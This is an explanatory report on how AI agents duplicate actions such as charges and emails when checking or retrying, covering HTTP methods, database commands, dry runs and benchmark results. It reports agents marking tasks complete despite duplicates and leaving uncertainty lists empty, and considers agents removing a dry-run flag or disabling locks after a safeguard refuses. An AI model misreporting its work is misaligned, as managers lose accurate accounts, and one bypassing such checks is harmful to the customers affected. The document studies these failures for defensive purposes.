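HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most online services use to exchange requests, distinguishes requests that only read from requests that are harmless to repeat. Every request names a method, such as GET or POST. Fielding (2021), in *HTTP Semantics*, the draft that became the standard RFC 9110, calls a method safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. The standard uses "idempotent" in the sense already introduced, but goes by the effect that the client intends. Every safe method is idempotent, but some idempotent methods are not safe:

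| Method | Typical use | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | Fetch a page or record | Yes | Yes |
| PUT | Replace a record with a new version | No | Yes |
| DELETE | Remove a record | No | Yes |
| POST | Place an order, post a message | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Idempotence matters most after a lost reply. According to Fielding, a client should not automatically resend a non-idempotent request unless it knows that repeating this particular request is harmless or can detect that the original never took effect.

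A check should be safe as well as idempotent. Suppose a manager asks an agent whether a colleague has deleted record 17. If the agent checks by sending a DELETE request, the record will be gone whether or not the colleague had deleted it. The agent could instead send a GET request to see whether the record still exists without changing anything.

Both properties concern what the client asks for, and the server may do more. Most servers log every request, including reads. Fielding notes that following an advertisement's link is a safe request that often charges the advertiser. An agent that opens its own firm's advertisement twice to check the link may therefore get the firm charged for two clicks. A server may also store a new revision for each of several identical PUT requests.

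Some websites also let a GET request trigger an action other than a read, as in Fielding's example of an address containing "page?do=delete". The site's owner is supposed to block such an action when it arrives by a safe method such as GET, because programs fetch addresses automatically to check links or build search indexes. If an address ending in "do=remind" sent a customer a reminder, an agent would send another reminder each time it opened the link to check it.

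The opposite mismatch occurs when a service uses POST for a search, often because the search terms are too long to fit in a URL. A harness cannot tell from the method that the request only reads data. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a new method for such searches. QUERY carries the search terms in the request body, as POST does, but it is explicitly safe and idempotent, so software can repeat it automatically.

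### A diagnostic that runs the statement

A database command that appears only to read data can also change it. In the database system PostgreSQL, the EXPLAIN command shows the plan for carrying out a statement and estimates the work involved, without running the statement. If the user adds the word ANALYZE, PostgreSQL runs the statement and also shows the measured times and row counts. The PostgreSQL manual's *EXPLAIN* page warns that the statement's side effects then happen as usual.

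Suppose an agent has raised every price in a shop by 10% and, to find out how many rows it changed, runs the same statement with EXPLAIN ANALYZE in front. This raises the prices by another 10%, because EXPLAIN ANALYZE executes the statement, even though the output looks like a report on the first change. The agent would cause the same duplicate if it used EXPLAIN ANALYZE first to check whether the statement was slow, then ran the statement normally. A harness that treats every command beginning with EXPLAIN as a read would allow both duplicates.

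People have trouble with this too. Johnston, in *Explain Analyze (Rollback off) Suggestion*, a post to PostgreSQL's developer mailing list, wrote that the behaviour was not self-evident, and pointed out that the database often commits the changes immediately. The manual recommends this precaution:

```
BEGIN;
EXPLAIN ANALYZE UPDATE products SET price = price * 1.10;
ROLLBACK;
```

BEGIN opens a transaction, a group of changes that the database keeps or discards as a whole, and ROLLBACK discards it. The agent gets its measurements and the prices don't change. All three lines must use the same database connection. If the agent's tool opens a new connection for every call and the agent sends the lines one at a time, the update runs outside the transaction and takes effect.

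In the same discussion, *Explain Analyze (Rollback off) Suggestion*, Haas and Lane considered having PostgreSQL roll back such commands automatically. Lane saw this as automating what people already do by hand. Haas warned that automatic rollback would have its own side effects, since each use would consume a transaction number and frequent use would make some database maintenance necessary sooner. According to the current manual, users still have to wrap the command in a transaction and roll it back themselves.

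In PostgreSQL, a rollback does not restore sequences, the counters that many tables use to number new rows. Once a statement has fetched a value, PostgreSQL never takes it back, because other transactions would otherwise have to wait. If an agent analyses a statement that inserts invoice 1042 and then rolls it back, the next real invoice will be number 1043, and an accountant may later ask what happened to 1042. An insert that skips existing rows can also use up numbers, so repeating it may leave a gap even if it adds nothing. Crunchy Data's *Sequence Manipulation Functions*, a copy of PostgreSQL's manual, adds that a rollback does not undo a command that sets the counter to a new value.

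These losses are small. The loss can be larger if the statement triggers code that contacts another system, because rolling back the database does not recall an email or refund a card payment.

### Running a migration twice

A migration is a script that changes a database's structure or contents, often to fit a new version of the software that uses it. If an agent reruns a migration to check it, the effect depends on the change the migration makes.

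A migration that raises prices by 10% multiplies each price by 1.1 every time it runs. If an agent runs it again to check that it worked, a product that originally cost $100 will cost $121 instead of $110. The second run succeeds and changes as many rows as the first, so nothing in the output shows the mistake. Customers may pay the wrong price until somebody notices.

If the migration adds a column called "discount" to a table, the second run normally fails with an error because the column already exists. This repeat does no harm, and the agent can learn from it that the first run worked, provided it interprets the error correctly. In tests by Sah and colleagues, a uniqueness rule protected a migration. Agents that simply retried the migration after a lost acknowledgement recovered in only 52% of the trials in which they could do the task without the fault. The models were small and were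 retrying after an error, so the figure is only weak evidence that agents may handle a refusal badly.

Suppose a script raises the prices and then adds the column, and the database commits each step separately. A second run raises the prices again before it fails because the column already exists. An agent would be wrong to conclude from that error that the second run changed nothing. If the script runs as a single PostgreSQL transaction, the error also undoes the second price rise.

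Migration tools such as Flyway and the one built into Django avoid the problem by keeping a history table in the database. Each time the tool applies a migration, it records the migration's name or number in the table. On the next run, it applies only the migrations that aren't listed there. If the agent runs the tool twice, the product still costs $110.

This protection works only if the agent runs the script through the tool under its original name. If the agent pastes the price change into a database console, the tool does not check the history table. If it copies the script under a new name, the tool runs the copy as a new migration. The protection can also fail if the database commits the price change and the history row separately and a crash occurs between the two.

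The history table is useful for checking as well as for blocking repeats. An agent that sees a price of $110 can't tell whether the increase has been applied unless it knows the earlier price. It can find out from the history table, and both tools have a command that lists the applied migrations without running any. An agent should generally confirm an action by reading a record of it. Web services often make this possible. Fielding recommends that when a server creates something in response to a POST request, it return the new item's address. An agent that has placed an order can then fetch that address as often as it needs to.

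### Repeated steps in recorded runs

There is little evidence on how often agents duplicate effects by checking their actions. Researchers have counted repeated steps in recorded agent runs, but mainly to measure wasted effort, and most of the repeats they describe are searches, file reads and tests.

The closest count comes from *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1,200 runs by coding agents on 300 programming tasks for cases where an agent reran the same tests without changing the code in between. Claude Code did this in about 50% of tasks, and a simpler agent running the model MiniMax-M3 did it in 83%, on average more than five times per task. In one run, Claude Code ran the same test eight times in the same way and kept getting the same error. The causes listed in the paper include agents not fully knowing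 how to run a project's tests and trying to recover a test's result.

These repeats took extra time and money but probably had few lasting effects, since the agents were working on benchmark copies of the code. Repeating a test would be more serious if the test placed an order on a live site. The habit seems possible to change. At best, a compact set of instructions written by Hu and colleagues reduced each of the three wasteful habits they studied by 39% to 89%. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) describes another approach, in which software around the agent uses a record of what the agent has read and changed to block redundant commands.

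Other counts are harder to apply. *CARE-PO* (2026) found that 1,307 of 7,964 tool calls, or 16%, closely matched an earlier call in both input and result, but the example it gives is a search task. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports that about 21% of one web agent's actions were repeats, but doesn't separate reading from submitting. That agent stops if it repeats an action more than three times on an unchanged page. This limit would let it submit an order three times, or more if the page changed after each order.

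*ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, counts a step as a duplicate only if nothing substantial has changed, so a second charge would not count. It offers a plausible reason why agents repeat steps, which is that they lack the evidence to decide whether an earlier call settled their question. *LAMB* (2026), a study of agents in simulated environments, distinguishes looking at something again from repeating an operation. In its household game, 16% of the actions taken by the agent it introduces were redundant, but none were repeated operations. That agent has a specially trained memory, so the result may not apply to other agents.

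Well-documented incidents are even rarer. The double currency exchange and the repeated webhook described earlier both followed a false report of failure, not a check. The repeated payment requests in AppWorld's baseline runs may include some checks, but the count alone is not enough to tell whether the agents were checking, were retrying or had forgotten the first request.

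## What can a dry run show, and what can it not?

An agent may try to check an action without repeating it by using a dry run, in which a tool reports what the action would do without doing it. The report describes the next attempt, and it gives information about the previous one only if the tool compares the request with what already exists.

### How much of the real path a dry run covers

The simplest dry runs only check permissions. Amazon EC2, a service that rents out servers, accepts a parameter called DryRun for this purpose. AWS's *dryRun* explains that EC2 then returns the error "DryRunOperation" if the caller has the required permissions and the error "UnauthorizedOperation" if not. A harness that treats every error as a failure would therefore handle "DryRunOperation" incorrectly. The result doesn't depend on whether an earlier request already started a server.

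Other tools compute the difference between the wanted state and the actual one. HashiCorp's Terraform sets up servers and databases from a configuration file that declares what should exist. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that the command reads the current state of the objects Terraform already manages, compares it with the file and lists the actions that would make the two match. Ansible configures servers by working through a list of tasks. Ansible's *Validating tasks* describes a "check mode" in which tasks that support it report the changes they would have made.

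In a dry run, Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, can process almost the whole request. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes how the server fills in default values, validates the request and passes it to extensions that may alter or reject it, but does not save the result. The response is as close as possible to the real one. However, according to Kubernetes, generated values such as unique identifiers will probably differ, so an agent cannot use an identifier from the dry run to search for the object later. Some business software works similarly. For example, AwardSpring's *Dry runs* describes a mode that fully validates a new donor record but does not change the database.

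An agent can also try an action in a copy of its environment. In *LEAP* (2026), a draft model proposes several actions ahead of the main model, and the tools run in the copy. If the main model chooses the same actions, the system adopts the copy's state without running the tools again. This works for files and databases that the system can copy, but the system cannot copy a payment service's ledger. If a tool in the copy still contacted the live payment service, the trial would charge the customer even if the main model then chose a different action.

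Many payment services also offer a test account, which accepts made-up card numbers and moves no money.

| Kind of dry run | Example | What a positive answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | EC2's DryRun | The caller may perform the action |
| Computed difference | terraform plan, Ansible's check mode | Which changes are still missing |
| Full processing without saving | Kubernetes' server-side dry run | The server would accept the request now |
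| Trial in a copy | *LEAP* | What the action does to the copy |
| Test account | A payment service's test mode | The request has the right form |

### A preview of an email

Suppose the agent emailed the receipt for the $120 charge and the call timed out. The email tool has a dry-run option, so the agent repeats the call with the option switched on. The tool checks the address, builds the message and stops before sending it. It never looks at the log of sent messages, so its answer is the same whatever happened to the first email:

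| | The first email went out | The first email got lost |
|---|---|---|
| The dry run reports | "Would send 1 message" | "Would send 1 message" |
| Receipts if the agent then sends the email | 2 | 1 |
| Receipts if the agent stops | 1 | 0 |

The dry run gives the agent no information about the first attempt, so the two outcomes remain observation-equivalent in Li's sense. The agent may still take "would send 1 message" to mean that one message is missing. A dry run of the charge would also leave the outcome of the first attempt unknown, and so would a charge in a test account, because that account has a separate ledger.

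A dry run of a creation request is more informative when the object has a unique name. *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for Kubernetes' dry-run feature, specifies that a dry-run request to create an existing object returns the error "AlreadyExists". An agent that tried to create an object called "shop-database" and lost the reply can therefore use a dry run to check whether an object with that name exists. But Kubernetes can also generate a random name for each new object. A dry run would then succeed even if the first request had worked, because the second object would get a different name.

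### When an empty difference confirms an action

Now suppose that a firm has one web server and its Terraform configuration declares two. The agent runs `terraform apply`, the command that carries out the changes, and the harness cuts the call off before a result arrives. To check, the agent runs `terraform plan -detailed-exitcode`, which ends with one of three codes:

- 0 if the declared and actual states match;
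- 1 if an error occurred;
- 2 if there are still changes to make.

If the code is 0, the second server is in place and the agent can stop. The agent needs the option because without it Terraform returns 0 after any successful plan, even one that lists changes.

This check works because the configuration states how many servers should exist. The email tool instead receives an instruction to send one more message, which is like adding $120 to a bill rather than setting an invoice to "paid".

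When a Terraform dry run shows no differences, it confirms the present state but not how that state came about. A colleague may have created the server, or a script that the agent ran alongside Terraform may have emailed the customers twice. Terraform also compares only the objects in its own records, so it can show no differences while an extra, unrecorded server is running and costing money.

A non-empty difference is weaker evidence. If Terraform crashes after the cloud provider has created a server but before Terraform has recorded it, the next plan will list the server as missing, and applying that plan will create a second one. The agent should check the provider's own list of servers before applying the plan.

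The first `apply` may also still be running. Terraform normally locks its records while it works, if the place where it stores them supports locking. A plan that cannot get the lock fails with an error, which is a sign that the agent should wait. An agent that turns off locking to avoid the error loses this protection. The `-refresh=false` option makes planning faster by not checking the real servers. HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect. For example, it could be empty even though somebody has deleted the server.

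A task may still make changes in a real run even if the dry run reports none. Ansible's modules, the components that carry out its tasks, "report nothing and do nothing" if they do not support check mode. According to TechTarget's *Try out an Ansible dry run in under 5 minutes*, this applies to the common modules for running custom commands, which Ansible skips. If a task runs a script that emails release notes, check mode will report no change for it, whether or not subscribers have already received the email.

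### Dry runs with effects of their own

A dry run that skips only the final step can still have side effects, because software that handles the request earlier may write something. In Kubernetes, the extensions that inspect requests can do this. KEP-576 gives the example of the extension that enforces quotas, which adjusts the remaining quota while it is still checking a request. If it did this in a dry run, each preview would use up quota for an object that nobody created. The design therefore required the developers to review every built-in extension and change those with side effects.

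The developers could not do this for admission webhooks, which are extensions that other people write and run outside Kubernetes. Each webhook has to declare its side effects instead. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* lists "None" and "NoneOnDryRun" as the acceptable declarations, the second being for a webhook that suppresses its side effects during dry runs. If a webhook that applies to the request has made neither declaration, the server rejects the dry run. Kubernetes' guarantee that dry runs have no side effects therefore depends on these declarations being correct.

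A user on a forum for the search software Elasticsearch reported such a rejection in the post *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*. According to the post, a webhook "does not support dry run" and its side effects were listed as "Unknown". The rejection itself is safe, but an agent might respond by removing the dry-run flag and sending the real request.

A dry run may also cost money. AWS bills dry runs on its encryption-key service as ordinary requests and counts them towards the same quota, so an agent that previews every call could reach the limit sooner and have its real requests refused.

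### When the flag does not take effect

A dry run does the most harm when it actually carries out the action. Kubernetes performs a dry run if the request URL contains `?dryRun=All`, but carries out the action if the URL contains only `?dryRun`, without a value.

Pelisse (2018), a Kubernetes developer, proposed in *Create dry-run query parameter on CREATE/UPDATE/PATCH/DELETE handlers* that any request with the dry-run parameter be treated as a dry run, even if the value was "false", because this seemed safer. Pelisse also wanted the parameter added early, since an older server that didn't recognise it would perform the real action. Agents face the same risk with any service that ignores unknown parameters. For example, AwardSpring uses `dry_run=true`, and an agent that sends this to a service that expects a different spelling may trigger the real action.

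In Ansible, a task's author can exempt it from check mode. An exempt task makes real changes even when the agent runs the whole list of tasks in check mode, so an agent should search the list for exemptions first.

Support for dry runs also varies between services from the same company. Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun," the New Feature* (2026) reports that Amazon added a dry run to Kinesis Data Streams, a service for moving data, only on 1 September 2026.

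Permissions offer little protection when an agent omits the dry-run flag. Kubernetes requires the same permissions for a dry run as for the real request, so a firm cannot use them to restrict an agent to dry runs. It could instead give the agent a separate dry-run tool whose code always sets the flag.

### Between the preview and the action

Even an accurate preview can be out of date by the time the agent acts. HashiCorp advises users to check the final plan again before applying it, because other changes may have altered the plan's effect. When an agent retries, the other change may be its own first request, which can take effect after the preview, just as it can after a read-back that shows no effect.

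Terraform narrows this gap by letting users save a plan to a file. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, applying the file makes only the changes listed in it, immediately and without asking for approval. The file also contains a copy of Terraform's records from before the plan. If the records have changed since then, Terraform does not apply the file and reports that the saved plan is stale.

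This refusal can stop a duplicate. Suppose the agent applies a saved plan that creates a server, loses the reply and applies the same plan again. The first run changed Terraform's records, so Terraform rejects the second. The agent should then make a new plan, because the refusal does not show whose change made the old plan stale or whether that change was complete.

If somebody changes a server by hand in the cloud provider's control panel, Terraform's records stay the same, so it still accepts the old plan. Terraform can also reject a plan without good reason. In *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, a user described plans that seemed to become stale because the file holding the records had a new timestamp, although its content was the same.

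*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for agents. In its example, an agent has read that a data snapshot passed validation and is ready for release. An audit update and a failed validation would both give the snapshot a new version number, but only the failed validation makes the release unsafe. A check that compares version numbers blocks the release in both cases. When an agent is trying to avoid duplicates, an unnecessary refusal usually means only that it has to run another preview.

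### Preview and commit in tools for agents

Some designers make the preview a separate phase of the tool call. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) divides a call into six phases: search, choosing between candidates, preview, execution, verification and recovery. Pan and Hou applied the design to 85 tools in a company system for managing work orders. In one example, an agent asks for a repair ticket for a broken coffee machine at the "downtown branch". The preview shows the specific store, the employee who would get the job and a request for confirmation. A separate execution request then creates the ticket.

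Only 25 of the 85 tools have a preview phase, and another 22 can act without one. The agent may skip the preview unless the tool belongs to the "commit" class, whose effects are irreversible or reach beyond the user's area.

The preview in the example would reveal a wrong store or a wrong employee. It would probably not reveal a duplicate, since its output doesn't mention existing tickets. For duplicates, Pan and Hou rely on idempotency keys. In their test, which did not count duplicates, the same model completed 32 of 50 tasks with conventional tools and 44 with the new ones. The new tools also had better search and clearer error messages, so the result doesn't show how much the preview contributed.

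*Cordon* (2026) puts the boundary around the whole task, before anything irreversible happens, and its view of the task includes pending effects. This could reveal some duplicates that a preview of each call would miss, because two pending $120 charges to the same customer would appear together. It would not help with a charge that had already left the system before its reply was lost.

No published experiment appears to have measured how often agents use dry runs without being told to, or whether this reduces duplicates. The closest experiment, in *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026), kept the task, model and injected failure the same and varied only what the tools offered. Tools with features such as idempotent retries and conditional writes reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points across three model families. Wang tested seven mechanisms, but preview was not one of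 them.

Research on checking actions in advance has mostly focused on whether an action is valid. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a checker that examines shell commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. A command that charges a customer again is as valid as the first, so a validity check can't identify it as a duplicate.

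## How often do current agents duplicate an action?

Nobody appears to have published a duplicate rate for agents in everyday use. Most available figures come from experiments in which a researcher deliberately makes a request fail and then counts the effects. The largest is LIMBO, Li's September 2026 benchmark, with 25,930 recorded runs.

### How LIMBO tests an agent

LIMBO's six simulated services handle social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployments. Li modelled their rules on real services. For example, billing accepts idempotency keys but email does not, and one social network offers no way to list existing posts. Each run gives the agent one of 12 kinds of task. In one, the agent charges two or three customers for an invoice and notifies the finance team. The longest task is rolling out an urgent software fix, which takes about ten writes across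 five services.

The agent can also wait, file a final report or ask a simulated human operator for help. The operator always knows what happened to a write that returned an error, and takes 15 simulated minutes to answer.

In most runs, one write goes wrong. Li defined 12 faults. Eight produce the hidden outcomes described earlier, and the other four are open refusals, such as a rate limit or a lasting outage. Late commits take effect either 90 seconds after the agent sent the request or after a random delay of 40 seconds to two hours. Each fault affects the same write in the same simulated world for every model, so no model gets easier faults than another.

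A program, rather than a language model, grades each run by comparing the task's requirements with a ledger of every effect the services committed, including those the agent later undid. The count starts only after pending requests finish, so it includes a post that goes live after the agent has filed its report.

Li tested nine models from five providers, mainly in a minimal harness that allows up to 40 tool calls per run. The rates by model come from the main experiment of about 7,500 runs.

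### Duplicate rates by fault

Li counts six of the nine models as frontier models. When an acknowledgement was lost, these six duplicated the effect in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked for it before retrying. The rate was 8% when the service returned a server error although the write had succeeded, 56% for late commits, and 74% for redeliveries.

Two weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, duplicated 18% of the writes with a lost acknowledgement and 47% of those with a misleading server error. With late commits and redeliveries, they did about as badly as several frontier models. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of runs with a duplicate, and the last shows how often the agent completed the task without one:

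| Model | Lost acknowledgement, misleading error or partial batch | Late commit | Redelivery | Exactly-once success, all faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% | 71% |
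| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% | 51% |

GPT-4.1 completed only 87% of its planned runs, so Li leaves it out of the pooled figures. Small differences in the table mean little because the 95% intervals are wide. For late commits, the interval is 51% to 82% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13% to 42% for GPT-6 Astra. Those two models clearly differ, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may not.

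The redelivery rates are nearly identical because only a key sent with the first request, or an idempotent write, prevents the duplicate. The 74% therefore mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's writes lack this protection, and a benchmark with a different mix of services would produce a different number.

When a commit is late, whether the action is duplicated does depend on what the agent chooses to do. In the run described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 looked for its LinkedIn post, found nothing and published a second one. GPT-6 Astra, given the same task and the same fault, also looked for the post, but then asked the operator instead of publishing again. By the time the operator could answer, the original post was online, and the release was announced only once.

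Models seem more likely to duplicate an action after a server error than after a timeout. The frontier models' duplication rates were 8% after a server error and 0.5% after a timeout, which suggests that models more readily take an explicit error to mean that nothing happened. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini sent a summary email and received an error, although the email had gone out. It immediately sent the email again and reported the task as completed.

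The frontier models kept their duplicate rates low while still retrying when needed. When a request had never run, agents completed the task in 99% of runs and created a duplicate in 0.6%. When a request was openly refused, they created duplicates in 0.4% of runs.

LIMBO's runs without a fault produced no duplicates, so they show no sign that agents repeat a successful action to confirm it. But there were only about 200 such runs, and a true rate of 1% could easily have gone unnoticed. LIMBO's tools also make most records easy to look up, and an agent trying to see a script's output again may behave differently.

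Agents were no more careful with actions they could not undo. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated an irreversible write, such as an email, without checking in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible writes. The difference could be due to chance.

### Removing the instruction to act once

Every LIMBO task ends with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Many real requests contain no such reminder, so Li removed it for six models and repeated the same runs:

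| Fault | Duplicates with the sentence | Duplicates without it |
|---|---|---|
| One that a read-back resolves | 12% | 22% |
| Late commit | 58% | 71% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

For faults that a read-back resolves, most of the increase came from weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. LIMBO's main figures are therefore probably too low for agents, especially cheap ones, that receive ordinary instructions.

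Most other changes in wording had little effect on the duplicate rate. It was 21% and 22% with two paraphrases of the general instructions, against 22% with the original. Adding a warning to each tool that its writes were not idempotent did not help either (24%). However, the rate rose to 34% when Li deleted the notes on how far each list or search lags behind.

The order of the options can also change how often a model retries. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model learned that a call had timed out and that a lookup had found nothing, then chose between retrying, stopping, waiting and leaving the matter unresolved. GPT-5.6 Terra chose to retry in 79% of decisions when that option came first in the list and in 97% when it came later. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 56% and 78%. These are rates of retrying, not of duplicates. The effect came mainly from two of the four tasks, and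 Liu and colleagues don't identify its cause.

### When software retries before the model can check

Li also tested a client library that automatically repeated a call up to three times after a timeout, a server error or a rate limit, as many libraries do by default. Across four models, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%.

| Model | Exactly-once success without automatic retries | With automatic retries |
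|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 79% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 51% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 59% | 48% |

The better models lost nearly all of their advantage, because the library had already sent the write again before they could check.

A firm could easily mistake automatic retries for an improvement, because they cut the average run from 8.7 tool calls to 6.6 and from 1.7 simulated minutes to 0.7. The agents still completed practically every task, if you ignore the extra charges and emails. Retrying only after rate limits and "service unavailable" errors left exactly-once success almost unchanged. In LIMBO, both errors mean that nothing has happened yet.

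UndoBench shows a similar effect with smaller models. Sah and colleagues set a harness to retry failed calls up to three times, whatever the error, and then withheld acknowledgements. Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, produced duplicates in 512 of 960 trials (53%). The rate was 60% for subscription renewals and 35% for wire transfers. In five workflows where nothing blocked a repeat, all 400 trials ended with a duplicate.

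In UndoBench, a fixed rule made the second call, while LIMBO's agents could check before retrying. The gap between this 53% and LIMBO's 0.5% for the same fault therefore doesn't measure how much better frontier models are.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, recorded 96 model responses and replayed them through several versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions. In 200 trials, the software either crashed just after an effect or received the same request twice. The simpler versions repeated the effect in 117 of the trials, and the version with the most safeguards in none. In another 100 trials with lost or delayed responses, a simple version repeated 66 effects. No model made a decision during these trials, so they don't measure how often a model chooses to retry.

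### What agents report after a duplicate

The 90% rate of false completion reports mentioned earlier (95% interval 78% to 96%) is for the 1,279 runs in LIMBO's main experiment that contained a duplicate. The reporting tool also includes a list for operations whose outcome is uncertain. In 80% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent marked the task as completed and left this list empty, so a manager who read only the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

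Most of these false reports were probably not attempts to hide anything. Li's pooled rates imply that about 85% of the duplicates came from late commits and redeliveries, which an agent can easily miss. But with a late commit, the agent had seen a timeout and could have listed that write as uncertain.

### Two related benchmarks

Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) used matched pairs of timeouts before LIMBO did. According to Li, Sun gave five models tasks from 81 software engineering templates. In each pair, the model received the same timeout twice, once when the service had carried out the request and once when it had not. The models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a stable idempotency key or a way to query the operation's status.

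Each pair includes a timeout where the request ran and one where it didn't, so an agent that always retries or never retries fails half the time. If a test had only one kind of timeout, one of those habits would get a perfect score. Sun's "about half" isn't comparable to the frontier models' 0.5% in LIMBO, because Sun counted blind retries, while Li counted duplicates by agents that could usually look up the result.

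Sanjana Gopnal Swamy's *IdempotencyBench* (2026) compares several retry methods and, like LIMBO, counts effects in a ledger that the agent cannot see. According to Li, its results come from scripted agents, which are programs that follow fixed rules. The results can therefore show which retry methods are dangerous, but not how often a language model would use one. Gopnal Swamy argues from them that exactly-once behaviour depends on the software that executes the actions, not on the prompt. In Li's instruction test, however, a single sentence roughly halved the duplicates on faults that a read-back resolves.

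### From injected faults to everyday rates

All these percentages are conditional on a fault. A rate of 56% for late commits does not mean that agents duplicate 56% of their actions. To get a rate per action, one also needs to know how often each fault occurs:

duplicates per action = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + …

Here *p* is the share of actions hit by a particular fault, and *d* is the duplicate rate when that fault occurs. LIMBO measures *d* for its own services and tasks. It does not estimate *p*, because Li chose how often each fault would appear. For the same reason, the last column of the table by model does not predict how reliable an agent will be at work.

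The same number of timeouts can lead to more than 100 times as many duplicates, depending on the type of timeout. Suppose a firm's agent makes 10,000 charges and ten time out. If all ten were lost acknowledgements, a frontier model's rate of 0.5% would give 0.05 duplicates, or one in every 200,000 charges. If all ten were late commits, the rate of 56% would give 5.6 duplicates, or about one in every 1,800 charges.

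Real timeouts probably include both short and long delays. When a healthy service is slow, the request may take effect a second after the timeout, and an agent that then lists the charges will find it. LIMBO's late commits take at least 40 seconds, and usually 90, so the 56% rate may be too high for such cases. But automatic retries in a client library could make the real rate much higher than the model's own behaviour alone would.

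The measured duplication rate also depends on whether a test covers a single decision or a whole run. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a single decision after a timeout, and in one control test it left the matter unresolved all 128 times. In LIMBO, the same model duplicated 65% of late commits. The tasks and settings differed, and so did the number of chances to act. A model that doesn't retry at first can still retry later in a run of up to 40 tool calls.

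### Records from agents in use

The most detailed field record comes from the currency-exchange agents described earlier. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* reports 108 writes to real accounts since 7 April 2026, with one documented double exchange. The implied rate of roughly 1% is a poor estimate of how often agents duplicate actions in general, because all the accounts belonged to the operator, the list of incidents is incomplete, and outsiders cannot check the transactions without their identifiers, which the paper withholds.

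The same record covers 87 runs of an agent that makes scheduled currency purchases, none of which produced a duplicate. The double exchange happened before the operators required the agent to confirm that a first attempt had left no effect. Even if the 87 runs were independent, the result would be compatible with a true duplicate rate of 3%. Only 28 runs succeeded. In another 28, the agent handed the matter to a person instead of repeating a write. Of the rest, 21 ended in an error and 10 in a safety stop. Based on the 28 successful runs alone, the true rate could be as high as 10%.

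*Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) examines 147 incidents on a platform whose agents write, test and repair software. In one incident, the platform ran the same task six times over four hours, and events from each run stayed in a shared log, which grew to 21 events. A test that expected one event found three and failed, although the component's code was correct. The team first suspected that the component was publishing duplicates, but withdrew that diagnosis after measuring its behavior.

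In another incident, an agent assigned to verify work made the same tool call 54 times in 11 minutes. Every call succeeded, so no rule about errors could have stopped it, and the loop continued until a person ended the run. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as a loop, not as a case of duplicate effects, but the same loop would have sent 54 messages if the tool had sent email.

The platform's own team diagnosed these incidents and tended to record the interesting ones. The paper doesn't report how many actions the agents performed, so readers can't calculate a rate from the 147 incidents.

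## Is it enough to check before retrying?

Checking is enough if the first attempt has finished and the agent can see its result. Lia and Dipta (2026) tested 16 models under this condition in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. In their benchmark, one of the agent's writes returns a server error after the service has either carried it out or undone it. The agent can find out which by looking, so they treat checking first as the correct response. This fault alone made the weaker models fail 34% of the tasks they had passed without it.

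An agent may check carefully before retrying and still create a duplicate if the first attempt commits after the check, or if the list it checks has not yet been updated to show that attempt.

### The verify-before-retry algorithm

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana move the check out of the model and into a wrapper, a piece of software between the model and its tools. The wrapper handles a charge as follows:

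1. It sends the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the service reports success or a definite failure, the wrapper passes this on and stops.
3. If the response is ambiguous, the wrapper waits and then runs a verifier, a read-only test of whether the intended result exists.
4. If the verifier returns "true", the wrapper reports success and sends nothing more.
5. If the verifier returns "unknown", the wrapper waits and checks again.
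6. If the verifier returns "false", the wrapper sends the request again with the same key.
7. Once the wrapper has used up its attempts, it reports failure.

The verifier has a third answer, "unknown", because a new charge can take time to appear in the list. Without this answer, the verifier would have to call a missing charge "false", which triggers a retry. The programmer still needs to know how long the list can lag to decide when a missing record means "unknown" and when it means "false".

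The verifier also has to test the whole intended result. For an invoice, it checks that the row exists and that the invoice number and amount are right, because a half-finished write may leave a row with fields missing. Programmers have to write a test for each kind of action, and they can easily leave something out. One task in the trial is to activate a customer and send exactly one welcome message. The test that Mansoor and colleagues print for this task covers the customer's status and activation time, but not the message.

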